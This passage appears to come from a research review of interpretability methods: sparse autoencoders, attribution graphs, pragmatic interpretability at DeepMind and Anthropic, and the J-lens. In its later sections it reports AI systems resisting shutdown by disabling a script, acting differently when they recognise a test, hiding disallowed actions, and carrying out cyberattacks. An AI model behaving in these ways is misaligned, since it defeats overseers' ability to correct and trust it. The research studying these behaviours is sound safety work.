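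Korznikov's team then turned to real models, mainly the 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2. They compared normally trained SAEs with three versions in which part of the SAE had to stay random. The first fixed the dictionary's directions at random values. The second let the directions move, but no more than about 37 degrees from their random starting points. The third fixed the encoder's weights instead. If the usual tests measure whether an SAE has learned a model's features, these constrained versions should do far worse.

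| Test | Ordinary SAE | Partly random SAE |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of reconstruction | 0.85 | 0.79 |
| Interpretability, rated automatically | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| Detecting concepts with a few latents | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| Editing one fact without changing others | 0.72 | 0.73 |

The differences are small, and on the last test the partly random version is slightly ahead. A good score on these tests is therefore weak evidence that an SAE has found the features a model uses. This doesn't prove that SAEs learn nothing, because the handicapped versions could still learn a great deal. With a fixed dictionary, for instance, the encoder can still learn when to use each direction. The problem looked worse when Heap and colleagues trained SAEs on language models whose own weights were random and found that, in several cases, the interpretability scores were similar to those for trained models.

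These results also cast doubt on whether the earlier variants had improved on one another. New variants often beat the previous best by only a small margin, and on the same tests a fully trained SAE scored almost the same as a partly random one.

### Detecting known concepts or discovering new ones

Sam Marks, an interpretability researcher who had used SAEs in several projects, disagreed with the lesson DeepMind drew from its experiment. In an exchange copied into the post's comments, he argued that even a perfect SAE might not produce probes that work better on unfamiliar data. The experiment tested whether classifiers improve when they depend on a few understandable concepts. They might not improve whichever interpretability method supplies those concepts, so in his view a failure shouldn't count against SAEs in particular.

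A member of the DeepMind team replied that the size of the gap still mattered. The team would have been content if SAEs had come close to the linear probe, but a large gap suggested that the SAEs hadn't found the right concepts. The fourth result above supports this reply, since even a probe that could use the whole reconstruction did worse. But Marks is right that the experiment didn't test whether SAEs can do something that a probe can't.

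To train a probe, researchers need to know what they are looking for and have labeled examples of it. An SAE produces a list of candidate concepts without either. Peng and colleagues argued in 2025 that SAEs are suited to discovering unknown concepts, while other methods are better for acting on known ones. DeepMind's team largely agreed, and said it was particularly excited about using SAEs to investigate puzzling failures in models. Lamsiyah and colleagues similarly recommend starting with a well-tuned probe to detect a known property, and say an SAE makes more sense for exploring many questions with the same dictionary.

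It's harder to show that SAEs are the best tool for discovery. Marks had helped run an exercise in which teams searched for a hidden goal that researchers had trained into a model. SAEs seemed useful there, but he later acknowledged that searching the training data by meaning also worked well. In DeepMind's experiment, the SAEs' one success was revealing false clues in datasets, and linear probes turned out to do that too.

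Marks was more hopeful about problems where the right labels don't exist. He and his colleagues had studied a classifier that guessed people's occupations from short biographies. In its training data, gender and occupation always went together, so the classifier had learned to rely on gender. A person could read the descriptions of the latents it used and switch off the ones about gender, without any examples where gender didn't match occupation. Someone later found that simply deleting gendered words worked well. Marks accepted this made the task less impressive, but he still thought harder problems of this type would favor interpretability. His opponent doubted that such problems would come up often, since a team with enough time to interpret a model could usually collect better data instead.

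### Training on one subject

In *Resurrecting the Salmon*, O'Neill, Jayasekara and Kirkby (2025) gave another reply, arguing that a general-purpose SAE uses its limited latents on common patterns and has few left for any specialist subject. They trained SAEs on about 195,000 medical questions and answers, using the same Gemma 2 models and dictionary sizes as Gemma Scope.

On medical text, their SAEs accounted for roughly 15 to 20 percent more of the variation in the activations than Gemma Scope's did. Their latents were also more specific, including one for infectious mononucleosis. Training used 49 million tokens, compared with at least 4 billion for each Gemma Scope SAE, so a small group could do the same for another subject.

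This fits the finding that SAEs mostly learn common features, because restricting the text makes a subject's rare features common. But an SAE trained on medical text should be better at reconstructing medical activations anyway, and the paper's main evidence is reconstruction and interpretability scores, the kinds of measure that partly random SAEs can also do well on. DeepMind tested a similar idea on a practical task with extra training on chats, which closed only half the gap to the linear probe. A fairer test of the medical SAEs would compare them with a probe on a task such as spotting a wrong diagnosis.

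### What happened after March 2025

DeepMind withdrew publicly but not completely. In December 2025, nine months after the post, it released Gemma Scope 2, a new suite for its Gemma 3 models. This was consistent with the team's stated position that it would no longer pursue better SAEs as a research goal but that people should still have them as tools. The team announced its broader turn towards practical safety work that same month.

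Leo Gao, first author of OpenAI's GPT-4 SAE paper, had moved on to sparse transformers by November 2025. Anthropic put much of its effort into a related type of network that predicts a layer's output instead of reconstructing its activations, and used it to build attribution graphs. So within about 18 months of the major SAE papers of 2024, all three companies behind them were giving more attention to other work.

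Other researchers continued to work on sparse autoencoders. The best available evidence is the survey by Lamsiyah and colleagues, who sorted their 138 studies by year and main topic. They included 1 study from 2023 and 18 from 2024, and the table shows some of the figures for 2025 and 2026.

| Main topic | 2025 | 2026, to 12 October |
|---|---|---|
| All studies | 53 | 66 |
| Design of dictionaries | 12 | 10 |
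| Describing and testing latents | 13 | 16 |
| Safety and alignment | 6 | 9 |
| Speech, images and other media | 1 | 11 |

These figures show no decline in SAE papers in 2026, but they can't rule one out. The authors chose studies that suited their survey and warn against reading the totals as a growth curve. They also dated each study by its published version, so a 2025 preprint that appeared at a conference in 2026 counts towards 2026.

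Preprints are a better guide to when people were doing the work. The survey cites at least seven preprints posted between June and September 2026, on subjects from hidden backdoors to statistical analysis of text. Other new papers include *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* from January 2026 and *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* from October 2026, more than a year and a half after DeepMind's post. In November 2026, Barez and colleagues still devoted a large part of a chapter to SAEs, their variants and their failures.

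The mix of papers has changed more clearly than the total. Studies mainly about designing better dictionaries fell from 23 percent of the survey's papers in 2025 to 15 percent in 2026, while work on speech and images grew from almost nothing. Researchers still propose new variants, such as the one in *Improving Robustness In Sparse Autoencoders via Masked Regularization* (2026), but a growing share are applying existing SAE designs to new areas.

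## Attribution graphs: fast uptake after an open release

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) can identify which features are active in a model, but not how they lead to one another or to the model's answer. An attribution graph traces these connections for a single output. Its nodes are features, and its edges show how much each feature contributed to later ones. Anthropic published the method in March 2025, the same month that DeepMind's team stepped back from SAE research. Two months later, Anthropic released free tools for building the graphs. By 2026, other researchers were using the method as a ready-made step in their own experiments.

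### From autoencoders to transcoders

SAE features are hard to trace through an MLP layer because each one is spread over many neurons, and every neuron applies its own nonlinear function. Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda addressed this in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (2024). A transcoder has the same parts as an SAE, but it predicts an MLP layer's output from its input, so it can replace the layer. Dunefsky and Chlenski did the work as MATS fellows, on models with up to 1.4 billion parameters. They found transcoders at least as good as SAEs, although *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), a survey, notes that published comparisons of the two rank them differently.

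In October 2024 Anthropic introduced crosscoders, which learn one dictionary for several layers at once. Cross-layer transcoders (CLTs) combine the two ideas.

| Network | What it reads | What it predicts |
|---|---|---|
| Sparse autoencoder | Activations at one place | The same activations |
| Per-layer transcoder | The input to one MLP layer | That layer's output |
| Cross-layer transcoder | The residual stream at each layer | The outputs of that MLP layer and all later ones |

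Much of the SAE toolkit carried over to attribution graphs. Anthropic's CLTs use the JumpReLU function from DeepMind's SAEs and a penalty on active features, and researchers still label a feature by reading the texts that activate it. Some of the problems with SAEs also remain. Anthropic's team wrote twelve prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with "during" but found no feature that was active on all of them, because the dictionary had split the concept into narrower features.

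### Building a graph

Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, trained CLTs on a small 18-layer model and on Claude 3.5 Haiku. A CLT predicts the output of the MLP at layer *n* as

*y*′(*n*) = Σ *D*(*k*, *n*) · *f*(*k*)

Here *f*(*k*) is the list of feature values at layer *k*, *D*(*k*, *n*) is the decoder from layer *k* to layer *n*, and the sum runs over all layers up to *n*. Replacing the MLPs with these predictions gives a "replacement model". For the 18-layer model, the best replacement predicted the same next token as the original 50 percent of the time, on a test that left out easy predictions.

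That is too inaccurate to explain the original, so the researchers make two corrections for each prompt. They add back the difference between each real MLP output and the predicted one, as "error nodes". They also freeze the attention patterns and the normalization scaling factors at their values in the original model. These corrections force the output to match the original's exactly, so the match is not evidence that the two work in the same way.

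Freezing makes the influence of one feature on another easy to calculate:

contribution of *s* to *t* = *a*(*s*) · *w*(*s*, *t*)

Here *a*(*s*) is the activation of the earlier feature *s*, and *w*(*s*, *t*) is the combined strength of all direct routes from *s* to the later feature *t*. Suppose a "Texas" feature has an activation of 4 and a weight of 0.5 to a "say Austin" feature, so it contributes 4 × 0.5 = 2. If the only other contributions are 1 and −0.5, the total input to "say Austin" is 2.5, and that feature becomes active if 2.5 exceeds its threshold.

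Even a short prompt can produce a graph with millions of edges, so a pruning program removes nodes with little direct or indirect influence on the output. The default settings typically remove about nine-tenths of the nodes and reduce the explained share of behavior by 20 percent. Researchers then label the remaining features and group similar ones by hand. Finally, they change some of the features in the original model and check whether the effects match the graph.

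### Dallas, Texas, Austin

In a companion paper, *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is". The model answered "Austin". It might have identified the state and then its capital, or memorized a link between Dallas and Austin.

In the graph, features for Dallas activated features for Texas, while features for the word "capital" activated features that lead the model to name a capital. These two paths met at features for saying "Austin". Another path went from Dallas to "Austin" without passing through Texas.

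When the researchers suppressed the Dallas features in the original model, the Texas features weakened but the features for naming a capital barely changed, and the model named other state capitals. When they suppressed the features for naming a capital, the model gave answers that weren't capitals. In the most convincing test, they suppressed the Texas features and activated California features, which they had found by running the same prompt with Oakland in place of Dallas. The model answered "Sacramento", which a memorized link between Dallas and Austin can't explain.

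Lindsey and colleagues roughly estimate that their graphs gave them satisfying insight for "about a quarter" of the prompts they tried. They chose the published examples from these successes, and they say that even in those examples, their findings cover only a small fraction of what the model does.

### Free tools and replications

Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (29 May 2025) announced a free software library and a website where anyone could generate an attribution graph. Michael Hanna and Mateusz Piotrowski, participants in Anthropic's fellowship program, wrote the library. Decode Research added the method to its site, Neuronpedia. The first graphs for Google's Gemma 2 used transcoders from DeepMind's Gemma Scope project, so nobody had to train new ones.

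In *circuit-tracer*, Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues (2025) attribute the slow spread of feature circuits to limited tools. Many libraries could train dictionaries, but only one could assemble features into circuits, and it required a dataset and a way to score the model's performance. Their library needs only one prompt and handled models of up to 14 billion parameters, compared with 2 billion for earlier open tools. Its PyPI page now lists transcoders for models of up to 27 billion parameters and a tutorial that runs on free cloud hardware.

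Other groups built their own versions. EleutherAI released a separate library, and Goodfire's *replicating circuit tracing for a simple mechanism* describes CLTs that the company trained largely by Anthropic's method. Researchers from EleutherAI, Goodfire, Anthropic, Decode and DeepMind then wrote a joint report (Lindsey, Ameisen et al.), in which they counted more than 7,000 graphs on Neuronpedia. Making a graph takes only a prompt and a click, so that figure is a better measure of curiosity than of research.

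The replications reproduced many of the original findings. Gemma 2, with 2 billion parameters, also got from Dallas to Austin through Texas, while using a shortcut in parallel. Goodfire studied the "greater than" task in GPT-2 and found features that raise the probability of suitable years. It also found a feature that favors even numbers after odd ones, which doesn't help with the task. The joint report calls the results on small models less "exciting" than those on Claude 3.5 Haiku.

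### Error nodes

Error nodes influence other nodes but have no inputs of their own, so tracing stops at them. Ameisen and colleagues used scrambled spelling to ask a model for malware, then tried to trace why it refused. Almost every node on the scrambled words was an error node, and the researchers couldn't find what triggered the refusal.

A common measure of this problem is the replacement score, the share of influence on the output that traces back to the prompt instead of to error nodes. In one example from Ameisen and colleagues, a graph built with a cross-layer transcoder scored 0.61 and one built with per-layer transcoders scored 0.37. Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues tried many other designs on GPT-2 and found that several promising ones didn't help. Training the transcoders to match the model's predictions more closely lowered the score slightly.

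They also tried choosing the most active features across all layers, instead of a fixed number in each. *Cross-Layer TopK* (2026) takes a similar approach and raises the replacement score from 0.577 to 0.617 with the same number of active features. The paper resembles the later SAE papers, which changed one component and reported a modest gain on a standard score.

Instead of using transcoders, *ADAG* (2026) traces the model's own neurons, which need no reconstruction. It uses the method from Arora and colleagues' work on neuron circuits. Ameisen and colleagues had found neurons much worse than transcoders, but they selected neurons by activity. *ADAG* selects them by their estimated effect on the output, so the results don't necessarily conflict.

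### Missing attention

The method copies attention patterns from the original model, so it can't explain them. For example, Claude 3.5 Haiku completes "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt" with "Sally". The graph traces this answer to the earlier "Sally" but doesn't explain why the model attended to that word. Circuits researchers had explained this kind of copying with induction heads in 2021, and Ameisen and colleagues admit that their method is arguably a step backwards in this respect.

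Four months later, Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, offered a fix. Before normalization, a head's attention score for two positions is

*q* · *W* · *k*

where *q* and *k* are the activations at the two positions and *W* is a matrix that belongs to the head. If *q* and *k* are each a sum of features, the score is a sum over pairs of features. With 100 active features at each position there are 10,000 pairs, and researchers can sort them by size. In the "Sally" example, the important heads were looking for names, and especially for the names of aunts and uncles. When the researchers removed the "name of aunt or uncle" feature from what those heads could read at "Sally", the model guessed common aunt names instead.

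This fix used SAEs again because two transcoder features can be many layers apart, and the number of possible routes between them through attention heads grows exponentially with the distance. Kamath and colleagues trained SAEs on the residual stream at every layer, so each edge crosses only one layer of attention. The drawbacks are that influence through the MLPs is no longer linear and the results may apply only to the prompt being studied. The list on PyPI still contains only transcoders for MLP layers, so a student who uses them with the standard tool gets graphs without the information this fix provides.

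### From one prompt to many

An attribution graph describes one run of the model. Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues note that a graph can show how a model computes 57 + 39 but not how it adds numbers in general. Ameisen and colleagues looked for general rules by calculating connections between features independently of any prompt. Many of the strongest connections linked features that are never active together, so those connections have no effect in practice. The results were easier to interpret when the researchers kept only features involved in two-digit addition. For example, features for "6 + 9" and "7 + 8" both feed into features for numbers ending in 5.

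Even this account may misrepresent the model. Other researchers have evidence that language models arrange numbers along a helix and add them using trigonometry, much like the small network that learned modular addition. Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues report that transcoders can "shatter" shapes like this helix into separate features, which look like a lookup table.

Researchers can also study many related prompts. In Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* for November 2025, Goel, Gurnee and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Haiku a set of 129 multiple-choice questions, all of which it answered correctly. When they added a statement that the user intended harm, accuracy fell to 48.1 percent. They used the attention method to find a refusal feature that keeps attention heads from attending to the right answer. Suppressing this feature raised accuracy to 93 percent. These results are much better evidence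 of a general mechanism than a single graph.

### Days of reading

Labeling and grouping features takes a lot of work. The forum post *automated circuit interpretation via probe prompting* describes printing out activations and annotating them by hand for several days before looking for a faster way. Ameisen and colleagues had tried automatic grouping, but no method covered all the cases they needed.

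At least three projects have since tried to automate this step. *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025) groups features by how they respond to related prompts. *ADAG* groups neurons by what influences them and what they influence, then describes each group. In *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs* (2026), a language model does the grouping. The researchers consider its annotations already useful, and they tried it in an open-ended search for interesting graphs. They tested only one model on a limited set of tasks, and their program ignores where in the network each feature sits.

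Automatic labels save time, but they can't correct a graph that misrepresents the model.

### Steps that the graph skips

A replacement model may reach the right answer by a different method than the original model. Olah (2025), in *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness*, compares this to sorting algorithms, which can produce the same list in different ways. Ameisen and colleagues tested for such differences by making the same changes to both models. The effects were similar one layer later but diverged more with each further layer.

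A more specific criticism is that CLTs tend to skip steps in a model's computation. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits*, listed at ICML 2026, describes a two-layer network built by hand to check whether *a* differs from *b* and *c* differs from *d*. The first layer makes the two comparisons and the second combines them. A CLT trained on this network reproduced both layers perfectly on all 16 possible inputs without ever activating a second-layer feature. It had learned a lookup table straight from the inputs to the answer.

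The training penalty encourages this. Activating another feature increases the penalty, but having an already active feature write to later layers adds almost nothing to it. In the LessWrong version of the work, the researchers also tested Gemma 2. With a CLT, nearly all of the direct contribution to the answer came from the first two layers, while with per-layer transcoders it was spread evenly across layers. This evidence is indirect, because nobody knows the model's true circuits.

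CLTs are popular partly because they produce shorter paths, which are easier to read. In one example from Ameisen and colleagues, the average path was 2.3 steps long with a CLT and 3.7 with per-layer transcoders. But the CLT graph in that example did not show a chain in which features for Copenhagen and Denmark reinforced each other, so a model may have taken an intermediate step even if its CLT graph has none. The Dallas result is safer because the graph did contain the intermediate step and the California swap confirmed it in the original model.

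### A routine tool with some crowded parts

At least ten works from 2026 use, extend or test the method. Four are applications:

- *Detecting Unfaithful Chain-of-Thought via Circuit-Guided Internal-External Discrepancy* (2026) looks for cases where a model's written reasoning doesn't match its internal computation. It uses circuit tracing as a standard operation.
- *WASD* (2026) uses the method to find neurons that control a model's behavior.
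- Singhal and Kumar, in *Believe it or Not*, trained a model to exploit hints without mentioning them, then used ready-made CLTs to look for anomalies inside it.
- Hanna and Ameisen studied whether models plan rhymes in advance.

Two more papers apply the method to new subjects. *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* (2026) traces what a linear probe detects instead of the model's next word, which Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues had listed as an open question. *DifFRACT* (2026) applies tracing to image generators. The other four are *Cross-Layer TopK*, the criticism of CLTs and the two annotation projects from 2026. The count of ten is a minimum and doesn't measure the rate of growth. Still, the survey by Barez and colleagues has separate sections on transcoders, CLTs and circuits built from replacement models, as one would expect for an established method.

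Anthropic itself appears to be publishing less about attribution graphs. RSS Parrot's mirror of the *Transformer Circuits Thread* feed contains at least five posts about attribution graphs or transcoders from March to August 2025. It lists six posts from April to July 2026, and none of their short descriptions mentions either topic. The team's change of priorities in December 2026 makes it less likely to resume developing the method.

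Compute and storage requirements mainly limit who can train transcoders. A CLT needs a decoder from each layer to itself and every later layer, so a 30-layer model needs 465 sets of decoder weights, compared with 30 for per-layer transcoders. Storing the activations for a billion tokens takes more than 130 terabytes, even for a model with only 1 billion parameters. Once someone has released transcoders for a small language model, using them takes little compute. Graphs for image generators take longer to make, and *DifFRACT* needed an average of 23 to 46 minutes per graph on a data-center processor.

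Attribution graphs therefore look like a routine tool for people who study models with free transcoders. Automatic annotation may already be getting crowded, with three similar projects in nine months, though the latest project's researchers see "much low-hanging fruit" left. Work on better transcoders could also become crowded if gains stay as small as the latest one.

Better counts of papers could test these explanations. If cost is the main limit, studies should cluster on the few models with free transcoders and spread to larger models soon after transcoders for them are released. If the method has become routine, the library should appear in the methods sections of many papers whose titles never mention circuits. Counts could also distinguish growth, in which more groups each year ask questions that earlier graphs hadn't addressed, from crowding, in which more papers repeat the same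 few tasks for smaller gains.

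## The turn to practical safety work at DeepMind and Anthropic

DeepMind and Anthropic explained their changes of direction in public, unlike the group that quietly dropped circuits in image models. On 1 December 2025, Smith, Neel Nanda and their DeepMind colleagues set out why their team no longer aimed to reverse-engineer neural networks completely. On 3 December 2026, Jack Lindsey described new priorities at Anthropic. Both groups had moved towards present-day safety problems, but DeepMind's researchers acknowledged giving up their old goal, while Lindsey described a change of emphasis.

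### What DeepMind's team gave up

The team had hoped that a deep, general understanding of neural networks would help people prepare for artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI about as capable as people at most work. Smith and his co-authors wrote that in practice they had mostly pursued the understanding itself. They now start from a safety problem that interpretability researchers are well placed to work on, an approach they call pragmatic interpretability.

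The change came partly because AI models had become more interesting to study. By 2025 they showed hints of scheming, cheated on tasks and recognized when someone was testing them, behavior that safety researchers had long discussed mostly in theory. Researchers had also become better at deliberately training such behavior into a model, which gave them test cases with known answers.

The other reason was disappointment with the ambitious approach. Larger sparse autoencoders (SAEs) kept finding new concepts in the error left by smaller ones, and the error showed no sign of going away. When researchers switched off one part of a model, other parts often compensated, as the backup heads did in GPT-2 small, which made the results hard to interpret. Modern models also write long chains of reasoning, choose each token partly at random and use outside tools, so even a perfect account of one pass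 through the network would explain only a small part of what they do. The team saw some progress on networks built to be interpretable, but no indication that the methods would become efficient enough for the best models.

Podcast host Robert Wiblin introduced an interview with Nanda by saying that the field's most ambitious vision was "probably dead". The team's statement is more cautious. The researchers couldn't rule out that complete reverse engineering would work with more time and investment, and they wanted it to continue as one bet among several. Asked whether they were just giving up, they answered "Maybe?" and conceded that in a strictly technical sense they were. This didn't trouble them much, because they no longer thought making AGI safe required near-complete understanding.

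Their new criteria also count against much earlier work. They recommend starting in settings that resemble future AI systems, and they exclude toy models and tiny language models such as GPT-2 small unless there is an unusually good reason to study them, because findings there may be quirks that don't generalize. The work on toy models of superposition and on the many circuits found in GPT-2 small would have needed such a reason.

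### One pair of prompts

The team's main example came from Anthropic, which ran its existing alignment tests on Claude Sonnet 4.5 before releasing it and found that the rate of misaligned behavior had fallen to zero. The model had become much better at recognizing tests, and it chose the most ethical action when it noticed one.

Lindsey's group of five people used steering to reduce this awareness. In its simplest form, this means subtracting a multiple of the difference between the model's activations on two prompts, one that suggests a test and one that suggests real use:

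*h*′ = *h* − α(*h*(test) − *h*(real use))

A larger steering strength α pushes the model harder towards treating the situation as real. Sonnet 4.5 misbehaved about 8 percent of the time with an evaluation-awareness vector subtracted. Nanda opened his talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* with this case the day after the statement came out.

The best vector came from a single pair of prompts. SAEs did no better than the simple vector, although DeepMind's researchers, who had worked on them the year before, would have predicted that SAEs would make it easier to steer against such an abstract concept. Lindsey's group did not need a detailed account of the model's internals either.

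The 8 percent figure is an uncertain measure of how often Sonnet 4.5 misbehaves when it thinks nobody is testing it. The vector might also contain concepts related to misbehavior, in which case subtracting it could cause some of the misbehavior it seemed to reveal. Smith and his co-authors doubted that this had happened but thought it was important to check. They also called current alignment tests "highly contrived". The case is better evidence that a simple method can usefully change a model's behavior than that the model's true rate of misalignment is 8 percent.

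### Proxy tasks

Researchers can't yet test whether a method will work on a future model, so the DeepMind team recommends proxy tasks, which have objective results on current models. Success at a proxy task should be evidence of progress on the real problem. Suppressing test awareness in Sonnet 4.5, for example, is a proxy for suppressing it in more capable models.

The team thought its SAE research would have gone faster with such tasks. In the six months after *Towards Monosemanticity*, its researchers felt they had learned little about whether SAEs could make any activation interpretable. They learned far more from practical tests such as detecting harmful requests.

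They illustrated this with several student projects. Helena Casademunt and Caden Juang, in the MATS mentorship programme, wanted to stop a model from learning a misleading cue in its training data. They used a deliberately strict proxy task in which every training example contained the cue and they couldn't change the data. After several ideas failed, they succeeded by identifying the parts of the model's activations that corresponded to the unwanted concept and removing them during training.

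Another MATS project began without a task. Constantin Venhoff and Ivan Arcuschin compared a model trained to reason at length with the base model it came from. The two made similar predictions for most tokens but differed sharply at the start of certain sentences, especially ones beginning with "Wait", where the reasoning model went back over its work. Given the word "Wait", the base model could also backtrack fairly well. Perhaps reasoning training had mostly taught the model when to backtrack. To test this, the researchers had the base model write the text and used the reasoning model only to signal when to backtrack. The combination recovered a substantial part of the reasoning model's performance.

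The team accepts this kind of exploration if it leads to a test like the last one. It suggests pausing after a fixed period, ideally about two weeks, to look for such a test, and usually dropping the project if there isn't one.

A proxy task can also mislead. Smith and his co-authors give the example of a lie detector that catches only explicit admissions such as "I should lie now". It could get an excellent score on a benchmark but miss a model that deceives people strategically. Replacing a reconstruction score with a practical task therefore helps only if researchers choose the task well and keep checking it.

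### Simple methods first

The team's other rule is to try the simplest methods first. The team advises researchers to spend a few days on prompting, reading the model's written reasoning, probing and steering, and to develop something new only if these fail. It accepts complicated methods that are ready to use, so researchers who already have trained cross-layer transcoders should treat attribution graphs as a standard tool.

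DeepMind's researchers followed this rule when they investigated why AI models sometimes resist being shut down. They gave Gemini 2.5 Pro a series of math problems and told it that asking for the next problem before finishing them all would trigger a shutdown. The model sometimes disabled a script to prevent the shutdown, even when explicitly asked to allow it.

The researchers read Gemini's written reasoning and found that the model was confused about whether to finish the problems or accept the shutdown. It couldn't do both, and it sometimes prioritized the problems. When they changed the prompt to say that shutdown took absolute precedence, Gemini always complied. They ended the investigation there, without examining any activations. Their explanation doesn't cover every model, though. Palisade Research, a non-profit safety group, later found that some of OpenAI's Codex models occasionally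 resisted shutdown even with the clearer instruction.

This investigation worked because Gemini wrote down the reasoning that mattered. A year later, when Anthropic explained its own change of priorities, one of the main reasons it gave was that models might write down such reasoning less often.

### Anthropic's new priorities

Lindsey reported that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without putting its reasoning into words. He also cited OpenAI's finding that the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. If models do more of their thinking internally, someone who reads only their text will miss more. He concluded that researchers urgently need to improve, test and use methods that inspect activations directly.

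Another reason for the turn was real misbehavior by AI systems. Claude and other systems have carried out cyberattacks on real people and systems, and have tried to cover up disallowed actions. Investigators want to know what a model was "thinking" when it acted and what in its surroundings influenced the decision. Lindsey's team has put significant effort into investigating such cases, including an incident during a cybersecurity test by the UK AI Security Institute.

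The team now concentrates on detecting misalignment that models don't put into words and on finding the causes of unwanted behavior. It also does basic research on how models think and on how the effects of training generalize to new situations.

Lindsey wrote that breaking models down into interpretable components had "historically" been the team's primary focus. The team was now "focusing more on" research likely to help safety soon, and on new work that describes model cognition "at different levels of abstraction". In *Circuits Updates* for May 2026, well into the year of change he describes, Purvi Goel, Isaac Kauvar and Nicholas Turner were still studying individual features and how to predict which ones will steer a model's behavior. Full decomposition is no longer the main goal at Anthropic, but the evidence doesn't support calling it abandoned.

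The two groups also work differently. According to Smith and his co-authors, Lindsey finds objective tasks useful as a final check but not very helpful during a project. One group he supervised, led by Christina Lu, began with the vague question of what the "Assistant" character in a chatbot is. After a month or two of trying things, the researchers found that one main direction in the activations seemed to represent it. Only then did they ask practical questions, such as whether strengthening it made the model harder to jailbreak. Smith and his co-authors thought that starting with a proxy task might not have worked here. They also noted that Lindsey's group was able to explore because it was among the first to study the internals of new Claude models, where there was plenty to find.

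### Putting activations into words

Anthropic published two methods in 2026 that suit these priorities, because both turn activations into something a person can read without tracing a circuit. The first was the natural language autoencoder, which Fraser-Taliente and colleagues introduced on 7 May. Like an SAE, it compresses an activation vector and rebuilds it, but the compressed version is a written description instead of a list of latents. One copy of the language model writes the description, another tries to reconstruct the vector from it, and training rewards both for accurate reconstruction.

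Anthropic used the method to audit Claude Opus 4.6 before release and found cases where the model believed it was being tested but didn't mention it. The training doesn't directly reward true or even readable descriptions, so the researchers checked their findings with other methods.

The Jacobian lens, or J-lens, followed two months later. Wes Gurnee, Nicholas Sofroniew and colleagues presented it in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, which came out on 6 July according to the blog post *Anthropic's New Paper* (2026). The J-lens builds on the logit lens from 2020. A language model multiplies its last layer's activations by a matrix *U* to score every token in its vocabulary. The logit lens applies *U* to an earlier layer's activations *h*, skipping the layers in between. This can go wrong if the earlier layer stores concepts in different directions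 from the last one.

The J-lens first translates the activations into the last layer's format:

scores = *U* · *J* · *h*

The matrix *J* is an average of Jacobians, which are tables of derivatives. Each entry measures how much one number in the last layer changes when one number in the earlier layer changes slightly.

Suppose each layer has only two numbers, and in the last layer the first stands for "cat" and the second for "dog". An earlier layer stores them in the opposite order, and the layers in between swap them. If the earlier activations are (0, 3), the model represents a cat, but the logit lens gives "dog". The Jacobian of a swap has the rows (0, 1) and (1, 0), so *J* · *h* is (3, 0), and the J-lens correctly gives "cat".

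Gurnee and colleagues found that the lens picks out a small, changing set of words for the concepts a model is reasoning with. Often these words are not in the prompt, and the model is not about to write them. They compare this set to the global workspace proposed in theories of the human mind, where many mental processes share access to a limited amount of information.

*A review of Anthropic's global workspace paper* calls the J-lens a straightforward upgrade to the logit lens that takes very little compute to use after the initial calculation. The reviewer adds that the lens finds the variables in a model's computation but reveals little about how the model calculates them, which circuits and attribution graphs were meant to show. A safety team may accept that limitation if it only needs to know that a model internally represents a situation as a possible test, even when its output doesn't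 mention this.

### Two variants in under four months

Others adopted the J-lens quickly because it was easy to use. Anthropic provided a software library, and a *Jacobian Lens* collection on the model-sharing site Hugging Face offers ready-made lenses for specific models. Neuronpedia, where the reviewer had hoped to see lenses, had already added them. *Anthropic's J-Lens a research engineer's analysis* found that monitoring a model with the lens adds almost no overhead to generating text, provided it watches for a small set of words.

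In an early negative result, *J-Lens a failed replication on GPT-2* reports that the logit lens beat the J-lens at all 11 layers tested in GPT-2 small and at 22 of 23 in GPT-2 medium. The J-lens won at the remaining layer by one place in a ranking. More data, different settings and other checks didn't change the outcome. GPT-2 is old and tiny by current standards, so the result is weak evidence about how well the lens works on Claude, but it shows that the correction for earlier layers isn't always an improvement.

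Researchers had already proposed two improved versions by the end of October.

| Method | Date | Main change |
|---|---|---|
| Logit lens | 2020 | Applies the model's output matrix directly to an earlier layer |
| J-lens | 6 July 2026 | First translates the activations with an average Jacobian |
| R-lens | Between July and October 2026 | Uses a different rule to calculate the Jacobians |
| J++ lens | October 2026 | Groups similar activations and discards groups that give poor readings |

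The R-lens replaces ordinary derivatives with layerwise relevance propagation, an older technique that divides the credit for a network's output among its inputs. The substitution is meant to make the readings more faithful in early layers.

The J++ lens, from Ayonrinde and Lindsey, keeps that change and addresses a problem with averaging. The J-lens gives equal weight to every position in the text it learns from, and some positions produce very noisy derivatives. If a derivative is 1 at nine positions and −19 at a tenth, the average is −1, which has the wrong sign for nine of the ten. The J++ lens sorts activations into clusters, calculates a Jacobian for each and learns how much weight to give them. In practice, the weights mostly remove the bad clusters. The result is still one matrix per layer, so J-lens users can switch to it without changing anything else. In Ayonrinde and Lindsey's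 tests, it was better than both earlier versions at revealing the intermediate steps in a model's reasoning.

The R-lens and J++ lens both change the same part of the original method, much as the later SAE variants did. Two variants don't make a direction crowded, but they appeared within four months of the original. It is encouraging that Ayonrinde and Lindsey tested whether the lens finds concepts the model uses to reach its answer, which is closer to what an investigator needs than the reconstruction score used for SAEs.

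By 23 November, other researchers were treating the J-lens as a standard tool. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) used its readings to help select individual neurons for safety tasks. The neurons detected harmful text better than keyword search, but usually less well than classifiers trained on labeled examples. They steered models about as well as trained methods did. They also helped show that most tested methods for making a model forget dangerous knowledge seem to hide the knowledge instead of removing it.

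### The case for full understanding

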